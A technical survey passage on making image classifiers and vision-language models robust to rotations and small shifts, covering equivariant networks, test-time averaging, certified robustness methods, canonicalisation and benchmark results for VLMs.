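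On ImageNet, the rotation-equivariant Swin-T reached 82.07% accuracy, compared with 80.99% for the original. Adding reflections lowered this to 81.10%. ViT-B improved from 77.18% to 80.28% with fewer than half the weights, but the Swin results are a fairer test because the ViT-B baseline was weak. It scored below the paper's own smaller ViT-S (78.23%) and well below DeiT-B (81.80%), which is the same size but has a better training recipe.

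*REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) drops position codes and uses convolutions to preserve the spatial arrangement, which also removes one obstacle to shift equivariance. Its attention step compares every position in every orientation with its neighbours in every orientation. With four orientations, this takes sixteen times as many comparisons as ordinary attention over the same positions. Zaheer and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier equivariant networks on rotated digits and tissue images, and also trained versions on ImageNet.

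*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to Mamba, an alternative to transformers that reads the patches as a sequence. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the equivariant network was more accurate than the original in nearly all settings, with about a third of the weights. The original lost much of its accuracy when the images were rotated. *Equi-ViT* (2026) changes only the step that turns patches into features, using the ring-shaped filters of *GMR-Conv*. Its accuracy on tissue images stayed steady across a range of test angles.

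## Averaging or realigning the image at test time

Getting the exact invariance of a Quick ViT requires training a new network. But an ordinary classifier also becomes invariant to quarter turns, with no change to its weights, if its outputs are averaged over all four orientations of each image. Another approach is to estimate the image's rotation and undo it before classification. Both test-time methods add computation to every prediction.

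### Averaging over a whole group

For a classifier f and a group G with |G| elements, the averaged classifier is

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(T_g x)

If a transformation h acts on the input, each term f(T_g x) becomes f(T_g T_h x). As in a group convolution, this only reorders the group's elements, so the sum stays the same. If a classifier gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 for the four orientations of a photograph, the average is 0.6, and it is still 0.6 if the photograph is turned sideways.

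Averaging predictions over a group of transformations takes one forward pass per element, so four for quarter turns and eight for the octic group. Circular shifts by whole pixels also form a group, but a 224×224 image has 50,176 of them. Adaptive polyphase sampling achieves exact invariance to these shifts with about 12% more inference time.

Averaging makes the answers consistent, but not necessarily right. In the example, it lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 for the upright photograph. Similarly, the MIT group's vote over ten copies lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's natural accuracy by twelve points.

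The argument fails when the average covers only a limited range of angles. Suppose the system averages over rotations from −15° to 15°. For a picture tilted by 10°, the average covers −5° to 25° relative to the upright version. The two averages share only 20 of their 30 degrees, so they can differ. The average probability of any class changes by at most 1/3, even if its probability swings from 0 to 1 over the unshared angles, and its lead over another class changes by at most 2/3. A label with a larger lead can't change, provided that two rotations in a row give exactly the same image as one rotation by the total angle.

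### Augmentation with averaging at test time

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compared augmentation with built-in symmetry on artificial data. The inputs were points in a ring on a plane, and each point's label depended on whether cos nθ was positive, where θ is the point's angle. This gives a pattern of n petals that stays the same when rotated by 360°/n. Random errors affected 5% of the labels.

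All the models used the same network with 1,185 weights. The equivariant model ran it on all n rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs. The augmented model also used all n copies in training, but only one at test time. The table gives the size of the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

| Rotations in the group | Equivariant | Augmented, one copy at test time | Augmented, averaged at test time |
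|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | Not reached | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | Not reached | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | Not reached | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | Not reached | 1,600 |

With averaging at test time, the augmented model matched the equivariant one exactly, including the accuracy after every epoch. This was inevitable because Adly's augmented model averages the n outputs *before* computing the loss, so the two models train identically. Training on the average also explains much of the failure without averaging at test time. If two copies of a positive example give outputs of 5 and −1, the average of 2 is right and the loss is low, but the second copy alone would be misclassified. Ordinary augmentation would penalise the −1 because it computes a separate loss for each copy. The middle column is therefore weak evidence against ordinary augmentation.

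The equality doesn't extend to G-CNNs, which average at the end but also keep orientations separate in their inner layers. Adly also calls the study exploratory. Its main estimate is that each doubling of the group's size saves 1.28 doublings of training data, close to the theoretical value of 1, but the more cautious confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72. A repeat with finer steps in training set size gave an estimate of −0.82, with an even wider interval.

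Adly is most confident in the result about averaging over the wrong rotations. A model that averaged over the same number of copies, but at misaligned angles, did clearly worse than the equivariant model and apparently worse than a model with no averaging. Averaging carries a similar risk for photographs if it includes orientations that change the label or hide the evidence for it.

### Certificates from random copies

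Randomised smoothing also averages over random changes to the image, but it adds a certificate: a proof that the label of a particular image stays the same throughout a range. For shifts, *TSS* moves the image by random distances drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B. Then no shift shorter than

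R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the averaged classifier's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 30 pixels, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, R is 70 pixels.

The number of random copies limits how large a shift the method can certify. On ImageNet, it certified 50.0% of images against shifts of up to 100 pixels with σ = 30, but none with σ = 20. Even if all 100,000 random copies receive the same label, they support a p_A of only about 0.99993 at the method's 99.9% confidence level. The largest possible R is therefore 114 pixels for σ = 30 and 76 pixels for σ = 20.

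This proof requires two shifts to equal one larger shift, which holds for whole-pixel shifts with mirrored edges. Rotations don't meet this requirement because they involve interpolation. Rotating an image by 15° twice blurs it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single 30° rotation. An attacker's image has already been interpolated once before the defender rotates it again, so the defender's random copies are no longer the ones the proof assumes.

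For rotations, *TSS* therefore adds random noise to the pixel values and covers the range with closely spaced angles:

1. Rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. Find a limit M on the distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N copies. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values. Measure it at finer steps within each gap, and add a margin for the fastest possible change between steps.
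3. Add random noise to each copy up to 10,000 times, classify the noisy versions, and calculate R from the labels, with σ now the standard deviation of the noise.
4. Certify the image if every copy gets the right label and has an R greater than M.

The finer steps only compare images and don't run the network. On CIFAR-10, this part took less than 2 seconds per image with 556 angles and 200 finer samples in each gap.

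The angles have to be close together because R is small. For ImageNet, σ was 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so R is 1.16 when p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, this allows a typical difference of less than one grey level out of 255 per value between an image and the nearest copy.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 test images and certification time per image on one T4 graphics card. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy under random and gradient-based searches for an angle that causes misclassification.

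| Images and rotation range | Ordinary, natural | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, natural | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, certified | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 98.6 | 11.0 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 88.6 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 88.6 | 21.4 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 141.0 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 74.4 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 2,358.1 |

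On CIFAR-10, the smoothed networks were much more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones, but they were also trained on rotated images and the ordinary ones weren't. On ImageNet, smoothing provided a certificate but lowered natural accuracy by 28 points, and the smoothed classifier was no more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, within the sampling error. Halving the noise raised natural accuracy to 55.6% but cut certified accuracy to 9.8%.

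Certifying an ImageNet image takes 39 minutes, but a developer needs to do this only once per test image. Running the model after deployment is the larger computational burden, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs many noisy copies of the image for every prediction.

### Certificates without sampling

Bound propagation leaves the classifier as it is and calculates limits on its output over a whole range of angles. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, is the method that most later work builds on. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how it works and present a faster version, Super-DeepG. In outline:

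1. Split the range into short intervals, such as 1° each.
2. For each pixel, calculate the value at several angles in the interval, then draw one straight line below these values and another above them.
3. Find a limit on how fast the pixel can change with the angle, and move the lines far enough apart that no value between the sampled angles can cross them.
4. Carry the lines through the network layer by layer to find the smallest possible lead of the right class over every other. If the lead is positive in every interval, the label is certain across the whole range.

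Step 3 uses a simple inequality. Let r(θ) be the gap between the pixel's value and the lower line, L the fastest rate at which the gap can change, w the width of the interval and m its midpoint. Then

r(θ) ≥ r(m) − Lw/2

Suppose the gap is 2 grey levels at the midpoint of a 1° interval and changes by at most 10 levels per degree. It could fall by 5 levels, to −3, at either end of the interval, so the line has to move down by 3 levels. Dividing the interval into tenths reduces the largest possible fall from each midpoint to 0.5 levels and usually makes the correction much smaller.

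DeepG finds the lines with an optimisation program and subdivides the intervals step by step, which is slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best lower line always touches at least one sampled value. Super-DeepG can therefore try each sampled value in turn, using a formula that a graphics card evaluates for all pixels at once.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduces a faster verifier, FGV, and a way to train networks that are easier to certify. FGV uses constant lower and upper limits for each pixel instead of sloping lines. The table compares these methods and smoothing on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°.

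| Method | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Time per image (s) | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TSS* | 83.2 | 70.6 | 52.8 | 500 |
| DeepG | 74.0 | 65.0 | 2,389.7 | 100 |
| Super-DeepG, same network as DeepG | 74.0 | 65.0 | 7.58 | 100 |
| FGV, network trained for it | 80.5 | 63.2 | 1.04 | 10,000 |
| Super-DeepG, same network as FGV | 80.5 | 63.1 | 0.97 | 10,000 |

Super-DeepG was 315 times as fast as DeepG, partly because it ran on a V100 graphics card while DeepG ran on a 20-core processor. FGV needs tiny intervals to be precise, and here it used 100,000 of them, each 0.0002° wide. On DeepG's network, which was not trained for FGV, FGV never certified more than 23% of images, however small the intervals.

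These methods add no computation at inference, because the system runs the original network once per picture and the developer calculates the proofs beforehand on test images. The proofs also have no statistical error. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, and they rule out smoothing because its guarantees are only probabilistic.

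Larger images remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network with no geometric training. *TSS* certified a larger share of images on full-size ImageNet for rotations of up to 30°, because smoothing needs only the network's predicted labels, however large the network is.

### What a proof adds to a grid search

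Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and grid accuracy is an upper bound. For the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier within ±30°, worst-case accuracy lies between 63.6%, from the proofs, and 69.2%, from the attacks. When the gap is narrow, a developer knows that a finer search would change little, which a grid alone can't establish.

A network may classify every rotation correctly even when the proof fails. For the same network, Super-DeepG certified 86% of MNIST digits within ±30° with 6° intervals and 98% with 1° intervals. The region between the lines also contains images that no rotation produces, and the network may misclassify only those. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) represents rotated digits with a generative network and reduces the average distance between the pixel bounds by about 40% compared with DeepG. The guarantee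 then depends partly on how faithfully the generator reproduces real rotations.

A proof can also show that a network is vulnerable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to show that a network misclassifies an image throughout a range of transformations, so turning the camera slightly would not correct the misclassification.

None of the certified accuracies above covers rotations and shifts together, the combination that did the most damage in the MIT tests. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) search for the worst combination using a global optimiser with a provable guarantee. Their tool, GeoRobust, needs only the network's outputs and takes a few seconds per image for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, networks with more weights tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped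 more than extra width.

### How a spatial transformer realigns an image

Canonicalisation replaces the many copies with one corrected picture. The spatial transformer of Jaderberg and colleagues is an early trainable version:

1. A localisation network, usually a small CNN, reads the image and outputs the parameters of a transformation.
2. A grid generator calculates where in the input to read each output pixel. For an output pixel at (x, y), the source point is (ax + by + c, dx + ey + f), where a to f are the six parameters. They cover rotation, shift, scaling and shearing, and a designer can restrict them to fewer.
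3. A sampler reads the input at those points, usually with bilinear interpolation.
4. The classifier labels the result.

Because bilinear interpolation is differentiable almost everywhere, the classification loss can train the localisation network along with the classifier. The module can also sit deeper in the network, where it realigns feature maps instead of the image.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared networks with the same number of weights. On rotated MNIST digits, adding a spatial transformer lowered a CNN's error from 1.2% to 0.7%. When the digits also varied in position and size, the error fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. They describe the added running time as very small. The module can save time if it crops the image so that later layers process fewer pixels, though shrinking the image this way can cause aliasing.

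However, the localisation network is an ordinary network, so its estimate isn't guaranteed to increase by 10° when the picture turns by 10°. In the ETH Zurich tests, spatial transformers still failed on many images under the grid attack.

### Estimates that turn with the picture

Write c(x) for the estimated orientation of image x. The system undoes it and classifies the result:

F(x) = f(T⁻¹_c(x) x)

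*CP$^2$* (2025) explains that realigning the image by its estimated orientation makes the prediction of any classifier f invariant to rotation if the estimate is equivariant, meaning that rotating the image by g changes the estimate by g. The correction then cancels the rotation, so the classifier always receives the same image.

Kaba and colleagues proposed in 2023 to learn such an estimator together with the classifier. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes their approach and adds a version in which the estimator can be any small network:

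1. Apply every transformation in the group to the image.
2. Run the small network on all the copies in parallel, giving one vector for each.
3. Compare each vector with a fixed reference vector by multiplying their entries and adding up the products.
4. Pass the copy with the highest score to the classifier.

Rotating the input only reorders the copies, so the method still selects the same one. During training, an extra loss term pushes the vectors apart so that one orientation clearly stands out.

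Suppose the small network needs 5% of the classifier's arithmetic for each of eight rotations. Canonicalisation then takes 1.4 times the arithmetic of a single classification, compared with eight times for averaging. The difference in latency may be smaller, because averaging can run its eight copies as one batch, whereas canonicalisation must estimate the rotation before the classifier can start.

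### Accuracy with large pretrained networks

*Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023), by Mondal and colleagues, applies canonicalisation to pretrained networks. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet50 using learned canonicalisation with that of one using rotation augmentation.

| Starting weights and method | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, rotated | CIFAR-100, upright | CIFAR-100, rotated |
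|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, augmented ±10° | 90.96 | 44.87 | 74.83 | 37.14 |
| Random, augmented ±180° | 84.60 | 81.04 | 61.07 | 59.42 |
| Random, canonicalised | 83.11 | 82.89 | 59.84 | 59.45 |
| ImageNet, augmented ±10° | 96.97 | 57.77 | 85.84 | 44.86 |
| ImageNet, augmented ±180° | 94.91 | 90.11 | 80.21 | 74.12 |
| ImageNet, canonicalised | 93.29 | 92.96 | 78.50 | 77.52 |

When training started from ImageNet weights, canonicalisation made accuracy on rotated images nearly equal to accuracy on upright ones, and it beat full augmentation on rotated images by about three points. With random starting weights, its advantage on rotated images was within the variation between runs. It had the lowest accuracy on upright images in every case, including CIFAR-100 with ImageNet weights, where it was more than seven points below narrow augmentation.

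Part of the reason is that the estimator starts out untrained, so its choices change as it learns and the classifier receives pictures in many orientations. Mondal and colleagues point out that this acts as augmentation, but a pretrained classifier that already handles upright photographs gains little from it. An equivariant estimator can also settle on any pose as the standard one, including upside down. To address this, they add a training term, the canonicalisation prior, which pulls the chosen poses towards the usual pose in the training data.

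### When the estimated angle is wrong

An estimator can be wrong in a consistent way. Suppose it reports 40° for an upright dog and 50° for the same dog tilted by 10°. Undoing the estimated rotation leaves the dog at −40° both times, so the classifier gives the same label, but that label may be wrong if the classifier was trained only on upright dogs. The canonicalisation prior addresses this kind of error.

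Inconsistent estimates cause more trouble because they also break the invariance. If two orientations have almost equal scores, a slight change to the picture can switch the choice, and the classifier then receives the picture turned by 90°. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that Kaba and colleagues' method has no continuity guarantee against such jumps. Its own method uses the classifier's output to choose the transformation. This can help because, for example, if two orientations tie with a score of 0.8 for "dog", switching between them leaves the highest score at 0.8. The transformations also don't have to form a group, so a designer could limit the search to ±30°. However, the classifier itself has to run on the candidates.

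An estimator that chooses among a few orientations often leaves small tilts uncorrected. With eight rotations 45° apart, the nearest correction for a 10° tilt is no rotation, so the classifier still receives an image tilted by 10°. A finer estimate allows a finer correction but requires interpolation, and in the ETH Zurich two-stage test, rotating the image back reduced accuracy far more than errors in the predicted angle did. Those images were only 32 pixels wide and had already been digitally rotated once. A camera system could correct the full-resolution photograph before shrinking it, which should lose much less detail.

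### Searching with foundation models

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) avoids training an estimator. Its method, FoCal, generates many transformed versions of the image and uses foundation models, large networks trained on image collections from the internet, to rank them by how typical they look. It then passes the most typical version to the classifier. This "vary and rank" search needs no dataset-specific training and no change to the classifier's architecture. But FoCal has to score every candidate with a large model before the classifier can run, so the delay grows with the number of candidates.

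Realigning an image to a typical view can also remove information that a task needs. A search that scores upright cars higher would rotate an image of an overturned car until the car appeared upright. The label "car" would still be correct, but an accident-detection system would lose the evidence it needs.

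## Vision-language models under small shifts and rotations

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in words. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors, and a language model processes them together with the question. Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel tests of two such encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, suggest that they have not learned to ignore small movements, even though they train on far more images than ImageNet contains, many of them crooked or badly framed. The tests measured changes in the encoders' internal features rather than in a VLM's answers.

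### Answers that change after a few pixels

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked the same question about 27 altered versions of each image and counted the changed answers. Eight versions were circularly shifted left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels. Two were rotated by 30°, one in each direction, on a canvas large enough to keep the corners. The rest were slightly cropped, padded or shrunk, or had a distracting phrase printed across them.

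The main dataset, NaturalBench, has 7,600 questions about photographs. It pairs each question with two images that have different correct answers, so a model can't succeed by guessing from the wording. The two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were tested on only the first 560 images. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed and the percentage of questions whose answer changed at least once. In model names, 7B means seven billion weights.

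| Model | Answers changed, shifts | Questions affected, shifts | Answers changed, rotations | Questions affected, rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 | 14 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5 | 14 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |

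Very large training sets therefore did not remove the problem in these models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL now have successors, so the percentages are for an earlier generation of models.

The changed answers cluster in certain questions. Eight shifts affected only 17% of the questions put to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with the 39% expected if every answer had an independent 6% chance of changing at each shift. For the same model, shifts affected 25% of the questions in TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. On SeedBench, a broader set of questions, they affected 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

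The rotation figures are harder to interpret. For most models, the share of affected questions is almost exactly double the share of changed answers. With two rotations, this would mean that almost no question was affected by both the left and right rotations, which is hard to believe when the shifts so strongly tend to affect the same questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share is slightly more than double even after allowing for rounding, which is impossible with two rotations. The test may have included more angles than the paper states, or the table may contain an error.

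Rotating an image should change the answers to some questions, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used another language model to separate questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, and repeated the test at every multiple of 30°. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed far more often, but a considerable number of the other answers changed too.

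The paper reports that at least one alteration affected 93% of the questions put to GPT-4o. This figure comes almost entirely from the printed phrases, such as 'Answer "No"', which alone affected 92%, so it does not measure geometric robustness.

### Are the changes coin flips?

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the answers do not change because "yes" and "no" were almost equally probable. If "yes" has a probability of 51%, almost any disturbance can turn the answer into "no", and the change means little. They turned sampling off, so the models always gave the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. They also show that shifting a picture of butterflies by two pixels changes Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" from "yes" to "no". As the picture shifts, the probability makes large jumps instead of staying near 50%.

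That example probably isn't typical, judging by the paper's statistics. Stability under image changes had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence, so the unstable questions were mostly those on which the model was unsure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of all questions correctly, and 88% of the 71% that stayed stable under image changes. This implies that it was right on only about 56% of the unstable questions, most of which had two possible answers, so it did little better than guessing on them, whatever probability it reported. Comparing the probabilities before and after each change, over the whole dataset, would show how often the model jumps from one confident answer to the opposite one.

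An unstable answer is a useful warning that the model may be wrong. Accuracy rose to 91% on the 43% of questions whose answers stayed the same under the image changes, ten rephrasings and translation into eleven languages. Checking all these variations takes 48 extra runs per question.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict from the stability of small open models whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. The classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% at the same precision. The gain is useful but limited, since about 82% of all Gemini's answers were correct.

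### Tilts of 5° to 30° in newer models

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 133 image alterations, including rotations of 5°, 15° and 30° but no shifts. One of their datasets was a sample of 869 MMBench questions, which depend heavily on the image. Accuracy on the unaltered images ranged from 85.3% to 90.7%.

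Rotation was never among the five most harmful alterations on MMBench for any model at any strength, which limits how much it can have lowered scores. A 5° rotation can have lowered any model's score by at most 2.8 percentage points, and a 30° rotation can have lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by at most 7.8. For InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, the upper bound at 30° is 11 to 13 points, so their losses could still be serious.

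These results are consistent with the changed answers in the earlier study, because a changed answer can also correct a mistake. Across all the mildest alterations on MMBench, 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.7 points, although nearly 3% of answers switched between right and wrong.

Flipping the image lowered accuracy more, by 10.3 points on average for vertical flips and 6.9 for horizontal flips. Flips mirror any writing and can swap left and right, so some answers counted as errors may correctly describe the flipped image.

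Longer reasoning didn't help consistently. Averaged over all 133 alterations, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points when answering directly, and its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, lost about 3.0. The two versions of the 4B model lost practically the same amount. Model size had a clearer effect, at least within a family. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* found the larger Qwen2.5-VL more stable, and *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports the same pattern across changes of position, size and orientation.

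### Relation questions after a quarter turn

A quarter turn tests something different from a small rotation, because it tilts the image far more than a slightly crooked camera would. *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied its effect on relation errors, in which a model recognises the objects but gets the connection between them wrong. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after a clockwise turn.

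| Dataset | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.61 → 73.03 | 75.41 → 71.73 | 72.25 → 65.20 |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.51 → 82.61 | 86.08 → 80.92 | 80.08 → 73.33 |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80.15 → 78.51 | 75.97 → 48.93 | 79.69 → 72.74 |
| MMRel, yes/no | 89.83 → 58.82 | 90.87 → 53.25 | 64.03 → 30.45 |

All three closed models have since been superseded, and the open models in the study are older still. On R-Bench, the same rotation lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.1% for Qwen2-VL 7B, from 79.8% to 75.4% for InternVL2 8B, from 81.2% to 77.3% for Llama 3.2 11B and from 80.3% to 78.9% for LLaVA-Next 8B. Rotating the image the other way gave nearly the same results. DeepSeek-Janus 7B scored exactly 64.66% in all three orientations, which seems more likely to come from giving the same answer to every question than from robustness.

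The large drop on MMRel probably overstates the models' weakness on rotated images. Shin and colleagues scored the answers against the labels for the upright images because, they argued, people mentally correct for the turn. But if a cup is to the left of a plate, a clockwise quarter turn puts it above the plate, and a model that describes the picture as shown is marked wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30%, well below the 50% that guessing would give on balanced yes/no questions, which suggests a systematic mismatch between its answers and the labels. The Reefknot losses of 4 to 7 points are a better guide to the weakness. Gemini's 27-point drop on R-Bench needs an explanation, since no other model lost more than 7 points there.

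The paper's noise experiments call for further caution because they mistakenly measure GPT-5.1's losses on R-Bench from a starting accuracy of 89.83%, which is its accuracy on MMRel.

### Telling the model, or turning the image back

Shin and colleagues tested two remedies for rotation with GPT-5.1 on Reefknot. Stating the rotation in the prompt hardly improved accuracy. Rotating the image back, a simple form of canonicalisation, worked much better. To detect the orientation, they used a small, separate network, which was correct on more than 99% of images rotated by 90° or 270°. The next table compares GPT-5.1's accuracy (%) on unrotated images with its accuracy on rotated images after correction. Perceptual questions concern position and orientation, and cognitive ones concern actions and interactions.

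| Reefknot questions | Never turned | Turned, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, cognitive | 95.36 | 95.04 |
| Multiple choice, perceptual | 74.09 | 73.84 |
| Yes/no, cognitive | 80.64 | 80.14 |
| Yes/no, perceptual | 72.04 | 71.59 |

Correcting the rotation brings accuracy to within half a point of its original level, although the paper's conclusion describes the improvement as partial. It requires running a small network once per image, but not retraining the VLM. Quarter turns are the easiest to correct because undoing them loses no detail, but a detector limited to them leaves small tilts uncorrected.

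The VLMs themselves are poor at detecting orientation. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an image was rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. On 50 images selected from those whose orientation was less obvious, GPT-5 correctly identified every upright image and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those turned by 90° and 59% of those turned by 270°. People scored at least 97% at every angle.

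Voting across rotated copies of an image helped weaker models identify its orientation. Niu and colleagues rotated each image by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked the model for the orientation each time, and subtracted the added angle from each answer before counting the votes. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on images rotated by 270° from 21% to 86%. However, the method needs four calls to a large model before the system can ask the main question, and finer angles would need more, so a small dedicated orientation detector is the better choice.

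The poor results from prompting fit with those from a related task. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models a short string of characters and asked what it would read after a half turn. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, a successor to Qwen3-VL, could read 96% of the strings in either orientation, but it predicted the turned reading from the original only 2.3% of the time. More explicit prompts gave no consistent improvement. Even when a prompt states the rotation, the model must still work out its effects, which models seem to do badly.

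### Possible causes

Patch boundaries are a plausible cause of errors under small shifts, since moving an image by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Saxena and colleagues similarly hypothesize that their results arise because local distortion and resampling produce patches unlike those the encoder learned from, but their experiments don't isolate this effect. A direct test would compare a shift of one patch with a shift of half a patch. That comparison can't be made cleanly with the 4 to 16 pixel shifts in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study, because Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 both use patches 14 pixels wide.

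LLaVA-1.5 was the steadiest model under shifts, perhaps partly because resizing made the shifts smaller before they reached its encoder. It reduces every image to 336 × 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift of a photograph 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of about 1.3 pixels.

Reducing the image to 90% of its size changed 8% to 9% of the Qwen2.5-VL models' answers but only 2% of those from LLaVA, Phi and InternVL. Qwen2.5-VL works close to the original resolution, so a smaller image gives it fewer patches. The other three fit images to fixed sizes, which largely undoes the reduction and leaves mainly slight blur. When the researchers padded the shrunken image back to its original size, objects reached the encoder smaller and in different places, and 5% to 6% of these three models' answers changed. This is indirect evidence that a new layout on the patch grid affects these three models more than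 slight blur does.

Position codes could contribute to both problems, because an object's code changes when the object moves or the image turns. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* reports that models were more accurate on objects near the edges than in the centre. This shows that position affects the answer, but not whether the position codes, the training images or the language model are responsible. For rotations, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the scarcity of tilted training images, which they did not test separately. They also found that alterations that changed the answer changed the models' internal activations more than those that didn't. This held at every layer, so it doesn't show which component starts the disturbance.

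### Fine-tuning on rotated images

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name an image's orientation, using 1,000 photographs from another dataset. Its accuracy on upside-down images rose from 5% to about 80% after some 7,000 training examples. Accuracy at 90° and 270° kept oscillating, rising at one angle as it fell at the other. They suspect that the encoder doesn't represent the difference between these two angles well enough. Because the experiment trained the model only to name the rotation, it doesn't show whether training on rotated images would make answers to ordinary questions steadier.

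The master's thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026) describes fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on rotated images with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small number of added weights. It claims that the model's descriptions were completely consistent at every angle after training on only 24 samples. Such training would take very little compute, but the claim needs a test on a large set of unseen images that also measures whether the descriptions are correct.
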